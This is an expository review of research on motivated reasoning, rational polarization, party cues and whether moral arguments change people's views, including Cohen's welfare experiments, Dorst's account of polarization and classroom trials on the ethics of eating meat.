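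In their model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial amateur answers at random, and a fully biased source supports whatever suits its side. If a listener thinks a minister is equally likely to be an impartial expert or fully biased towards the government, the minister's praise for a government policy is still some evidence that it worked. A biased minister would praise the policy either way, and an impartial expert would praise it only if it worked, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A listener who gave the policy a 0.5 probability of having worked should raise that to about 0.67. An admission that hurts the speaker's own side is more persuasive. If the minister says the policy failed, the listener should be certain that it did, because only the impartial expert would say so.

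Young and de-Wit report that the model predicted people's answers in two studies. But the participants were judging what a character in an imaginary country should conclude, and had no side to defend. The studies therefore show that people understand how to allow for bias. They leave open whether people do so fairly in disputes where they have a side.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86, which is 28 per cent less. In the control group, 34 per cent abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22 per cent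 of those who read the warning.

People who read the strong warning also wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this result comes closest to what theories of motivated reasoning predict. But a sensible person who had just learned that a salesman was on commission could equally react this way, so the identification problem arises again. Most of the persuasive effect remained even with the warning.

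People also rely on their community to tell them which sources are reliable. In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that those who reject climate science or vaccines are mostly reasoning well. Nobody can check more than a tiny part of what they believe, so everyone has to trust others, and it makes sense to trust people who seem competent and concerned for one's interests. If those people are mistaken or dishonest, good reasoning will lead to false beliefs. Levy compares misleading signs of expertise to pollution, and thinks cleaning it up would help more than teaching people to think critically.

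Levy's account explains why Ana and Ben might start so far apart. It explains less well why a patient would trust a doctor about everything except the one vaccine that has become a party issue, although warnings from people the patient trusts might account for that too. It also can't explain Thaler's result, because people trusted True News and Fake News selectively even though neither had a community, reputation or signs of expertise. Trust in one's own side may explain most disagreement about facts, with wishful thinking explaining some of the rest.

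### Can people expect to drift apart?

In 2014 the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that two Bayesians can even change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Suppose there is a rumour that a factory is leaking chemicals. Ana again starts with a 0.8 probability that it is true, and Ben with 0.2. The company denies it. Ana thinks the company denies 60 per cent of true rumours, because it has something to hide, and only 30 per cent of false ones. Ben thinks it denies 30 per cent of true rumours and 70 per cent of false ones. After the denial, Ana rises to 0.89 and Ben falls to 0.10.

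Dorst, in *Rational Polarization* (2023), accepts that such cases are possible but argues that they don't explain polarization that people can predict. Ana couldn't have predicted which way she would move. By her own estimates, she had a 54 per cent chance of hearing a denial, which would raise her to 0.89, and a 46 per cent chance of hearing nothing, which would lower her to 0.70. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 0.8, where she started. On the standard view, this average must always equal the starting belief, so a rational person never expects new evidence to move them in a particular direction.

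Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will shift. Dorst went to a liberal university while an old friend went to work in a rural town, and he thinks both could have predicted how their opinions about guns would diverge. Nobody can comfortably believe that guns make people less safe while also thinking that their own belief is irrational. Dorst thinks it would be special pleading to call only the friend irrational, because their changes of opinion were equally predictable.

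Dorst's solution depends on evidence that is hard to interpret, as in a word puzzle where you see a few letters with gaps and have to judge whether any word fits. If you find a word, you are certain, but if you don't, you may have missed an obvious one, so it isn't clear how much your confidence should fall.

Suppose 50 of 100 puzzles have an answer and you find 25 of the answers, so you fail on the other 75 puzzles. After each failure, a standard Bayesian who knew these figures would lower her confidence that the puzzle has an answer to one third, and her average confidence across all the puzzles would stay at 0.5. If you aren't sure what a failure means and lower your confidence only to 0.45, your average rises to 0.59, so you end up believing that about 59 of the puzzles have answers, although you expected 50 at the start. Looking for an answer still makes you more accurate on average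 than not looking.

Dorst suggests that people who scrutinise an opponent's argument are in the same position. Finding a flaw is clear evidence, while failing to find one is ambiguous. Over years of checking mostly the other side's arguments, a person's views could shift a long way, with each change looking like an improvement.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard rule that Dorst gives up. It argues that dropping to one third in the puzzle would be more accurate than dropping to 0.45, so someone who can see that she will end up at 59 should correct for it now. Dorst would answer that this requires her to know exactly how good she is at finding words, and that the standard rule wrongly assumes rational people never doubt their own rationality. That is a fair answer for someone doing the puzzle for the first time, but a weaker one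 for someone who has argued about guns for twenty years and could have checked a few arguments on her own side to see how often they have flaws.

Dorst conceded in a 2019 essay for Phenomenal World that he couldn't establish that people's actual reasoning is rational, only that this kind of reasoning could be.

### Beliefs that pay

The philosopher Daniel Williams puts more weight on motives. Like Kahan, he thinks that when being wrong does them no harm, people drift towards beliefs that their group rewards. He adds that people still need reasons for what they want to believe, so commentators and politicians compete to supply those reasons in return for attention, money or status. Williams calls this a marketplace of rationalizations.

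In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a critic on the same forum disputes the idea that motivated reasoning exists for social purposes. The critic notes that people rationalise when they have no audience, for example in the computer game *Civilization*, and make excuses when an apology would plainly do them more good. Williams could reply that a habit can be useful on the whole and still misfire, but the critic reasonably objects that this reply would fit almost any behaviour.

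Thaler's participants answered an online survey that paid them for accuracy. If motivated reasoning required social reward to be present, they should have shown no bias, but they did. Perhaps people keep the habit when social reward is absent, or perhaps they like their party to be right. To separate Williams's explanation from Levy's, an experimenter would have to change how much a group rewards a belief without changing how well informed the group seems. Little and Nunnari's assigned arguments come close to this, since the assignment gave people a reason to want one side to be right but no information about whether it was.

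### From facts to values

Ana and Ben disagreed about something that was true or false, and a source could be right about it 90 per cent of the time. It is hard to say what it would mean to be right 90 per cent of the time about whether the state may execute murderers. Berker pointed out that moral questions have no agreed set of right answers. People therefore can't learn whom to trust on them the way they learn which weather forecast to trust. Many philosophers also object to believing that abortion is wrong purely because a friend says so. Levy's defence therefore works better for the facts that bear on a moral question, such as whether executions deter murder, than for the moral question itself.

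Thaler's method needs questions with numerical answers, so it can't detect motivated reasoning about values, but a test of whether presentation order affects people's judgments can. However, order also changes verdicts on trolley cases, where nobody has a side to defend, so researchers need to show, as Little and Nunnari tried to, that the effect is stronger when people do have a side.

Motives are also harder to separate from starting beliefs when the question is about values. Someone who rejects an argument for execution because she can't bear the state killing a prisoner may be expressing her moral view rather than letting a wish distort it. By contrast, a judge who is lenient because the defendant is his nephew would probably be ashamed if somebody pointed out the influence. Whether the person would disown the influence is a better guide to bias here than whether feeling was involved,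 although people aren't always honest with themselves about what they would disown.

People can scrutinize moral claims unevenly too. A man who enjoys bacon may spend an evening looking for a flaw in the argument against factory farming and never examine his belief that eating dogs is wrong. Kelly's excuse applies if he finds a real flaw, but he should also check whether the same flaw undermines arguments he likes. Williams's explanation probably applies too, and may be stronger for moral opinions than for factual ones. Hardly anyone loses money by being wrong about the ethics of abortion, and friends are likely to mind a moral disagreement more than a mistake about the murder rate.

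## How far does party loyalty set people's moral positions?

If friends mind moral disagreement more than mistakes about the murder rate, people have a reason to take their moral positions from their group. American researchers have mostly tested this with political parties, because they can change the party named in a news story without changing anything else. They use the term "party cue" for information about which position a party or its leader supports.

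### Cohen's welfare experiments

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen ran the best-known experiments on party cues. In one, reported in *Party Over Policy* (Cohen 2003), he recruited 79 firmly liberal or conservative students with strong feelings about welfare. Each read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. One version of the proposal paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. The other paid $250 a month and cut families off permanently after a year and a half. Hardly any real programme came near either extreme. The report also said that 95 per cent of Democrats in the House of Representatives and 10 per cent of Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse. Students rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

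| Proposal | Liberals' rating | Conservatives' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Switching which party backed the policy moved support by 2.3 points among liberals and 2.8 among conservatives. The policy's content did not divide the two groups, and conservatives gave the highest rating in the experiment to the lavish programme when Republicans backed it.

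The students could tell the policies apart. In a second experiment, with 54 liberals, those who heard nothing about the parties' positions preferred the generous welfare policy to the harsh one, by 4.75 to 3.31. Those who heard that Democrats backed the harsh policy and Republicans the generous one preferred the harsh policy, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as those who said they knew less.

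Hardly any of the participants thought they were following their party. On a seven-point scale, students in the first experiment said that the details of the proposal (5.71) and their own philosophy of government (5.88) had shaped their opinion far more than what the typical Democrat or Republican believes (3.25). Participants saw more party influence in other people than in themselves. In Cohen's last experiment, 49 liberals rated the influence of their party's lawmakers at 3.43 for themselves, 5.24 for other Democrats at their university and 5.61 for Republicans.

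That last experiment also suggests that a party cue changes how people picture a policy and which values they apply to it. The students read about a job training scheme and wrote an editorial for or against it. Without a cue, 76 per cent wrote in favour, but when the report said that Democrats opposed the scheme, 71 per cent wrote against. Some students who knew of the Democrats' opposition wrote about dumping poor people into menial jobs, though the scheme was the same. Students without the cue gave similar weight to personal responsibility and to helping people in need, while those with it gave more weight to helping people in need.

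So the party may have changed which moral value the students thought was at stake, as well as their opinion of a welfare bill. But an editorial is meant to persuade, and someone arguing against a scheme will naturally pick the values that count against it. The students were also committed partisans at one university, the samples were small, and parties rarely unite so completely on real bills behind a position that contradicts their reputation.

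### When the details outweigh the party

In 2011 the political scientist John Bullock reported two larger experiments on health care, with 2,473 and 3,713 American adults. Participants read news stories in which ten of the sixteen paragraphs described the policy. They took in these details even when told the parties' positions. Changing the policy from an expansion of benefits to a reduction moved attitudes by 21 to 28 per cent, while reversing the parties' positions moved them by 9 to 11 per cent.

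Perhaps people lean on their party when they know little else about a policy. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) tested this in two large experiments. Giving people information about the policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This helps explain Bullock's result but not Cohen's, because Cohen's students had plenty of detail and remembered it well.

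Another difference is how far apart the parties seem. In 2013 James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus asked people about drilling for oil and about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. They varied the strength of the arguments and whether the parties appeared sharply divided. According to the summary in Pate, He and colleagues' *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), people moved towards their party's position, and judged its arguments stronger, only when the parties appeared polarized. Cohen's figures of 95 and 10 per cent are for very polarized parties.

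Pate and colleagues also describe a 2014 study of opinions on an energy law. Participants who expected to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more than a control group did. Those who expected to justify their opinion of the law answered much like the control group. If people normally followed their party against their better judgement, expecting to justify their opinion should have made them follow it less. Perhaps the control group was already trying to be accurate, or the instruction was too weak to matter.

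Cohen invented the positions he attributed to politicians, but Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used real ones. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, so they could truthfully attribute either to him. The people most likely to follow him, in whichever direction, were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. If self-described conservatives will follow their leader to a liberal policy, the label may describe their group more than their principles. The experiment can't show whether they were following Trump or the party.

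Party cues are also less clear outside experiments. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of a 2025 paper by Rasmus Skytte, reports that most people barely changed their views when cues appeared as they do in ordinary news coverage, where they are often subtle and surrounded by other information.

### An argument against one's own leader

People can follow a party leader and still respond to arguments. If loyalty made them ignore the other side, an argument should persuade them much less once they learn that their own leader rejects its conclusion. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants read a message, some learned that their party's leader (Trump or Joe Biden) took the opposite view, and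 some got both.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that party leaders' positions changed people's attitudes, often by more than persuasive messages did. But the messages worked about as well whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. Suppose an argument alone raises support for a policy by 4 points out of 100, and the leader's opposition alone lowers it by 6. Together they should lower support by about 2 points if people weigh each separately, and by close to 6 if loyalty makes people dismiss the argument. The results fit the first pattern. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes people as treating the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence. The results held up when Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the study in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*.

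The leaders' positions came without the supporting arguments that partisan media usually provide, so opposing arguments might persuade people less in a real dispute. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that people stop listening once they know their party's position.

### Is abortion like a tax bill?

Most of these experiments were about welfare, taxes or energy. Cohen expected party cues to matter less on abortion and capital punishment, because people already have a fixed idea of the facts and of what is morally at stake. In an LSE (2019) blog post, the researchers behind another study also suggest that people need less guidance on abortion. They found that people followed their party, whichever side it took, on issues where the liberal and conservative positions were hard to tell apart. But they tested taxes, preschool funding and unemployment benefits, so their suggestion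 about abortion is an extrapolation.

In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) tested whether people follow party cues less on issues they care about. They asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. Several weeks later they asked for people's positions, sometimes telling them that Trump took the liberal or the conservative side. They scored answers from −1 (opposing the liberal position) to 1 (supporting it). A liberal cue moved Republicans who didn't care about an issue 0.32 in the liberal direction, and those who cared very much 0.22. A conservative cue moved those who didn't care 0.06 in the conservative direction, and those who cared very much 0.18.

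Caring about an issue therefore made Republicans somewhat harder to pull away from their party's usual side and easier to push further towards it. The difference is modest, and the estimates are imprecise. A shift of 0.22 would result if 11 in every 100 committed people switched from opposing a liberal policy to supporting it because of one sentence about Trump. Importance also differs from moral conviction, since a soybean farmer may care a great deal about tariffs without seeing them as a moral issue.

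A person's resistance to a party cue today doesn't show where their conviction came from. A Republican who adopted the party's position on abortion in 1990 might now hold it so firmly that no politician could change it.

### Does party shape attitude, or attitude party?

To study slower influences, researchers use panel surveys, which question the same people several times over years. A Democrat who opposes abortion can resolve the mismatch by becoming a Republican or by coming to accept abortion. With surveys in 1992 and 1996, for example, a simple analysis estimates two equations:

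attitude in 1996 = *a* × attitude in 1992 + *b* × party in 1992

party in 1996 = *c* × party in 1992 + *d* × attitude in 1992

If *b* is above zero, people who agreed about abortion in 1992 came to hold different views on it according to their party. If *d* is above zero, people who shared a party came to differ in party loyalty according to their views on abortion.

Mitchell Killian and Clyde Wilcox found this second kind of drift in 2008. In particular, Democrats who opposed abortion were more likely than other Democrats to become Republicans. Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman had found in 2006 that, among people who knew where the parties stood, those who thought an issue important tended to change party to fit their opinion, while the others tended to change their opinion to fit their party. Abortion was one of the three issues they studied.

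Paul Goren and Christopher Chapp made the strongest case that moral attitudes shape party loyalty in 2017, using four panel surveys that covered 1992 to 2012. Party and religion influenced people's views on abortion and gay rights, but those views also changed party loyalties and religious attachments, sometimes by as much or more. Yet in 2005 Goren had found that party shaped broad values such as equal opportunity and moral tolerance, and that those values did not shape party. Perhaps a vague commitment to tolerance is easier to adjust than a definite view about abortion.

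Benjamin Highton and Cindy Kam followed one generation of Americans from 1973 to 1997. Between 1973 and 1982, party loyalty shaped people's positions on issues, but between 1982 and 1997, their positions shaped their party loyalty. Many voters in the 1970s couldn't have chosen a party by its stand on abortion, because the parties had not yet clearly divided over it.

Panel surveys also have weaknesses. They measure party more accurately than opinions, because two people who both say that abortion should "sometimes" be legal may mean quite different things. Their parties help show who is more liberal, so *b* looks larger than it is unless researchers correct for this. Joining a church might also change a person's party and attitude together, without either causing the other. Still, it is hard to conclude from these studies that voters simply absorb their party's morality. On abortion, many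 seem to have chosen their party to suit their moral views.

### Moral foundations

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues trace both party and attitude to something deeper. Their moral foundations theory holds that humans evolved several kinds of moral intuition, which cultures and individuals develop to different degrees. The usual list now has six:

| Foundation | What it responds to | Group |
|---|---|---|
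| Care | Suffering | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Cheating and unequal treatment | Individualizing |
| Liberty | Bullying and domination | Individualizing |
| Loyalty | Betrayal of one's group | Binding |
| Authority | Disrespect for legitimate rank or tradition | Binding |
| Purity (or sanctity) | Degradation of the body or of sacred things | Binding |

Individualizing foundations protect individuals, and binding foundations hold groups together. Liberty is the hardest to place in either group, since Haidt added it later and conservatives appeal to it as often as liberals do.

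In 2009 Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek found that liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave more equal weight to all five foundations then on the list. In one study they asked people how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog in the head or privately burning their country's flag. In 2012 Spassena Koleva and colleagues studied 24,739 people and found that the foundations, especially purity, predicted opinions on disputes such as abortion and same-sex marriage, even after the analysis allowed for ideology and churchgoing.

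These studies measured foundations and politics at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith used panel data in 2019 and found consistent evidence that people's ideology predicted their later answers about moral foundations. In 2017 Smith, Hatemi and others had reported that individuals' foundation scores varied a good deal over time, and that these changes did little to explain changes in their political attitudes. If the foundations were the deep, stable source of ideology, one would expect the scores to be steadier and to predict later political attitudes. But part of the instability may be noise, because a questionnaire that measures foundations badly will make them look both changeable and like weak predictors of political attitudes.

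The standard questionnaire may also favour one side's groups, since several items concern soldiers, national pride or traditional roles. In 2014 Jeremy Frimer and colleagues found that conservatives viewed obedience more favourably than liberals did when the authority was someone such as a commanding officer. Liberals viewed it more favourably when the authorities were environmentalists, and the two sides agreed about obeying an office manager. So some of the apparent difference in moral foundations may be a difference over whom to obey. Campaigners who phrase arguments to suit the other side's foundations could still succeed, because they only need people to respond to those concerns now.

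### When following the party makes sense

Most people don't have time to study every bill, and *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* accepts that following a party can be an efficient shortcut. But people who take it may ignore information and support policies they would otherwise oppose.

The reliability of following a party as a shortcut depends on the party's record. Suppose Maria worked out her own view on ten issues before looking up her party's position, and agreed with it on eight. If an eleventh issue is like the others, she can adopt the party's position without studying the issue and have about an 80 per cent chance of reaching the view she would have reached by studying it. But suppose she had looked up the party's position first each time, and then read the details as Cohen's students did. She might have agreed on all ten, but she could learn almost nothing from that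 record, because the party's position might have shaped her judgments. The shortcut also depends on the party's positions being related to her values, so a leader who has been on both sides of an issue is a poor guide to it.

Someone who follows a party cue may be learning about the policy, just as people sensibly rely on any source they trust. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, warns against treating evidence that endorsements change opinions as evidence about partisanship itself. But Ferrari (2024), in *Does informing partisans about partisan bias reduce partisan bias?*, found that telling people about partisan bias weakened some of the effects of party cues, presumably because people were unhappy with that influence and corrected for it.

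Relying on a party's position works best when people already hold a moral view and need to judge whether a policy fits it. A woman who opposes the death penalty but can't follow a complicated sentencing bill can reasonably check how a party that shares her view is voting. Like other trusted sources, the party is a poorer guide to whether executions are wrong.

Parties also group their moral positions together. Cohen notes that American conservatives appeal to the sanctity of life against abortion and to justice in favour of execution, and he thinks the two positions have no inherent connection. A conservative can answer that the fetus is innocent and the murderer isn't, which is a relevant difference. But other combinations are just as coherent. The Catholic Church opposes both abortion and the death penalty, and an American who agrees with it on both will disagree with each main party on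 at least one.

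## Do moral arguments change moral views?

An American who opposes both abortion and the death penalty can't have copied that combination from either main party, but may have got it from a church or been persuaded by an argument. Most experiments on capital punishment gave people evidence about crime, and this changed their beliefs about deterrence more than their support for executions. Arguments that execution is wrong, or that murderers deserve it, address the moral question directly, but Haidt thinks they seldom change anyone's mind.

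### How often people switch sides

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. Participants then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and chose again. People who read only opposing reasons switched slightly more often than people who read only supporting reasons. Whatever they read, most people kept their first choice, and that choice predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. People also rated the reasons for their own side more highly, however they said they had chosen.

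Someone who rates the familiar arguments for the death penalty highly may have weighed them years ago and found them good, in which case the rating isn't a sign of bias. To test this possibility, the same team used five less heated issues, including fracking, animal testing and standardised school tests (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019, *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*). They gave 3,001 people eight reasons for a position, eight against it, or all sixteen, and asked whether they had considered each reason before. Most people again kept their position. People still preferred the reasons on their own side when the analysis controlled for how much they knew about the issue and how new the reasons were to them.

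But counting how many people switch sides understates how much people respond to reasons. Suppose 100 people support animal testing, and their confidence that they are right is spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent. They read eight opposing reasons, which cut everybody's odds by a third. Someone who was 75 per cent sure (odds of 3:1) drops to 67 per cent (odds of 2:1) and still supports testing. Only the people who started below 60 per cent, about 20 of them, switch sides. The other 80 keep their position but are less confident in it.

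In many cases, people who kept their position became more confident in it after reading reasons on both sides. This increase leaves out everyone who switched, so it doesn't necessarily show attitude polarization. Suppose ten people are only just in favour of fracking. After reading the reasons, five become slightly more confident and five change sides. Average confidence among the remaining supporters has risen, although the group as a whole has moved against fracking.

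People also change their answers without any argument from an experimenter. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants rated the same scenarios on three occasions. Nearly half said they had thought about the scenarios or discussed them outside the study, and 16 per cent said that this had changed their mind about at least one. This group accounted for 16 to 19 per cent of all the changes in ratings, depending on the sessions compared and how the researchers counted, which is about what one would expect from any random sixth of the participants. So most changes had no connection with reasons that people could report. Many may have been random variation, as when someone unsure between two points on a scale picks one this week and the other next week.

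### Do ethicists behave better?

Professional ethicists study moral arguments for a living, but they do not seem to behave better than other professors. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) summarises a long series of studies in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the two groups. Ethicists were no more likely to give to charity, donate blood, answer students' emails, vote or keep in touch with their mothers. They were no less likely to steal library books, and those in 1930s Germany were no less likely to have joined the Nazi party.

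The findings on meat are less clear. In one survey, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, yet they reported eating it about as often. But in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May, who defend the power of moral reasoning, count meat as the one area where ethicists do behave differently.

Kumar and May also point out that ethicists mostly write about public policy, and that studying abortion doesn't make people better at returning library books. They accept that philosophers may be unusually good at inventing excuses. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that professors made whatever changes philosophy was going to inspire back when they were undergraduates. Schwitzgebel thinks people largely behave as their colleagues do, so an ethicist whose opinions change may still behave like the rest of the department.

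In the survey about meat, philosophers differed from other professors in their opinions but hardly at all in their reported diet, which fits Schwitzgebel's explanation. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that arguments don't change people's *views*. It isn't strong evidence that they do, either, because people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become philosophers.

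### Better arguments and awkward cases

Experimenters can avoid that problem by assigning arguments at random, and can learn more by varying how good the arguments are. In 2012 Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave people a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, with either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence. The strong argument, like Singer's about the footbridge, was that people's automatic aversion to incest is a product of evolution and so a poor guide to whether a particular case is wrong. It was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when people had to spend time thinking before they answered.

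This is what we would expect if people respond to the quality of an argument. It is also evidence against the idea that reasons cannot change people's judgments about incest.

In another experiment from the same 2012 paper, people who solved tricky puzzles before reading sacrificial dilemmas rated the utilitarian option as more acceptable, by 3.77 to 3.25 on a seven-point scale. This difference did not appear when Fereday repeated the experiment in 2019, with figures of 3.54 and 3.66, according to Pereira (2023), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*. The repeat had only 84 people in the main comparison, and most participants already knew the puzzles. It also tested a general push towards reflection rather than arguments, and such pushes have had little effect in other studies too. Still, the original result was only just significant with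 92 people, so the companion experiment on arguments also needs support from larger samples.

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tried to weaken people's belief in a general principle with a single case. Their participants tended to agree strongly that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". After reading about a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one person and transplanting the organs, they were less confident in the principle.

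Nobody had told the participants that the principle was wrong. People rarely think about all their moral beliefs at once, so they can hold two conflicting beliefs for years without noticing, and the transplant case makes the conflict apparent. Becoming less confident in the principle is a reasonable response. So is deciding that the surgeon should operate, although few people are tempted by that. Perhaps some participants had never meant "always" literally, and the case only led them to state their existing view more precisely.

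### Two lessons about eating meat

Schwitzgebel ran two trials of moral argument in ordinary philosophy courses with the philosopher Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. Before the first trial, Singer and Cokelet, who had taught the ethics of eating meat, expected students to buy less meat afterwards. Schwitzgebel, who had studied ethicists for years, expected no detectable difference.

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week of term, about half of the discussion groups worked on an article by James Rachels, which argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering that factory farming causes. The other groups worked on an article by Singer, which argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could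 save a life. Students in both conditions could also watch a campaigning video, and then debated their article for 50 minutes.

About a week later, 1,032 of the students filled in an anonymous questionnaire. In the meat group, 43 per cent agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students bought on campus with their student cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to exclude small snacks. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

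Few students, if any, became vegetarians. Only two of the students with enough receipts to judge clearly were vegetarian after the class, and one of them had bought no meat before it either. Most of the change seems to have come from many students eating a little less meat.

There were reasons to doubt the result. The researchers could assign students to groups more or less at random for only part of the trial, and all the teaching assistants who led the meat groups were vegetarians. A second measure found no difference between the groups. Students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, a third of them used the vouchers, and about 10 per cent of users in each group bought a meal without meat. Students who thought factory-farmed meat unethical also bought only slightly less of it (a correlation of −0.13).

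The second trial, in the autumn of 2019, addressed some of these doubts. This time all 730 students studied Rachels's article, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. Half the groups watched the video, which contains graphic footage from factory farms, while in the other half the assistants tried to keep the discussion unemotional. The researchers asked for students' opinions before and after the class, and compared their purchases with those of students who weren't taking any of the courses.

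| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43%, against 29% in the charity group | 54%, up from 37% before the class |
| Students with purchase records | 495 | 113, plus 226 for comparison |
| Meat in purchases of $4.99 or more, taught students | 52% to 45% | 51% to 42% |
| Same, students not taught about meat | 52% to 52% | 52% to 53% |
| Meat in all purchases, taught students | 28% to 25% | 30% to 23% |

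The video made no difference to opinions. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 56 per cent among students who didn't see it and from 35 to 51 per cent among those who did. The video may have had more effect on purchases. Meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of purchases among students who saw it and from 30 to 25 per cent among the others, whose drop only just reached significance. Having a vegetarian teaching assistant made no detectable difference to purchases. Reading and discussion therefore seem to be enough to change opinions, without shocking pictures or a vegetarian teacher.

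That still doesn't isolate the effect of the argument. At the end of the class, students could pledge anonymously not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39 per cent did, with the share ranging from 5 to 79 per cent across groups. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Haidt would call that social persuasion. The class could also have worked by reminding students of facts about farming that they normally avoid thinking about.

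The changes in behaviour probably don't last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues saw no fading over several weeks, but their records didn't cover a much longer period. Jalil and colleagues followed 215 economics students at Occidental College in Los Angeles for an academic year after a class on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less. The share of lunches and dinners with meat fell from 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to about its old level.

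Meat was also a favourable subject. The researchers picked it because students were unlikely to have settled opinions about it, and because philosophers who write about factory farming largely agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so a good discussion should push students in one direction. A good discussion of abortion would push them in several directions, so the average opinion might not change even if half the class changed their minds.

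### Giving money away

In the first trial, the students who read Singer's case against luxuries were *less* inclined than the other charity group to say they would avoid spending large sums on them (an average of −0.33 against 0.04, on a scale from −3 to 3). This could be a rare backfire effect on a moral question. It could also be that these students had learned from Singer how much he counts as a luxury, including restaurant meals, and so took the question to cover more spending than the other group did.

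Other researchers have used real money to test written arguments for giving. Kumar and May describe experiments from several laboratories in which some people read a philosophical argument for helping the global poor and others read nothing or an unrelated text. Everyone then said how much of a bonus they would donate if they won one. Those who had read an argument pledged slightly more, and arguments that were as engaging as stories did best. People pledged right after reading, so the difference may partly reflect a text about poverty reminding readers of charity, which an unrelated text wouldn't do.

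### Who responds to which argument

These trials used arguments about suffering, which almost everyone thinks matters. An argument from loyalty or purity may be a good reason for one reader and no reason for another. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested this on nine issues. They predicted that individualizing arguments, such as those about suffering, would move everybody, and that binding arguments, such as those from loyalty or purity, would move only conservatives.

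In 2018, researchers asked Americans on Mechanical Turk how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from −100 to 100. The statements opposed pornography, adultery, racist speeches, suicide and police violence, and supported bigger government, universal healthcare, military spending and same-sex marriage. A week later, the participants rated the statements again, after one group had read a short individualizing argument for each, another had read a binding argument for each, and a control group had read nothing. For pornography, the individualizing argument was that the business exploits women, and the binding argument was that it is indecent and encourages sin. For same-sex marriage, the individualizing argument was that a ban is discrimination, and the binding argument was that married couples make society more stable.

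The analysis covered 375 people who had passed two checks on whether they were paying attention. The table gives the average change in agreement.

| | No argument | Binding arguments | Individualizing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Compared with the control group, individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives about 9 points toward the position argued for. Binding arguments moved conservatives 8 points toward that position and liberals about 2 points away from it, though the liberals' shift is indistinguishable from zero. Nine points is 4.5 per cent of the 200-point scale, close to the five percentage points that Coppock typically finds for political arguments.

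In this experiment, conservatives responded to both individualizing and binding arguments. Earlier researchers on "moral reframing", which recasts an argument in terms the other side values, had mostly assumed that conservatives respond only to binding ones. The result fits how conservatives rated their own values. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated individualizing concerns slightly above binding ones (3.2 against 2.9), while liberals rated them 3.7 and 1.8.

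The evidence is suggestive at best. Most groups had around 50 people, several differences were only moderately significant, and nobody measured opinions again after the day of reading. On three of the nine issues, binding arguments moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction. Leaving out those three strengthened Jansson and Strimling's result, but they could just as easily be a sign that the pattern doesn't hold on every issue.

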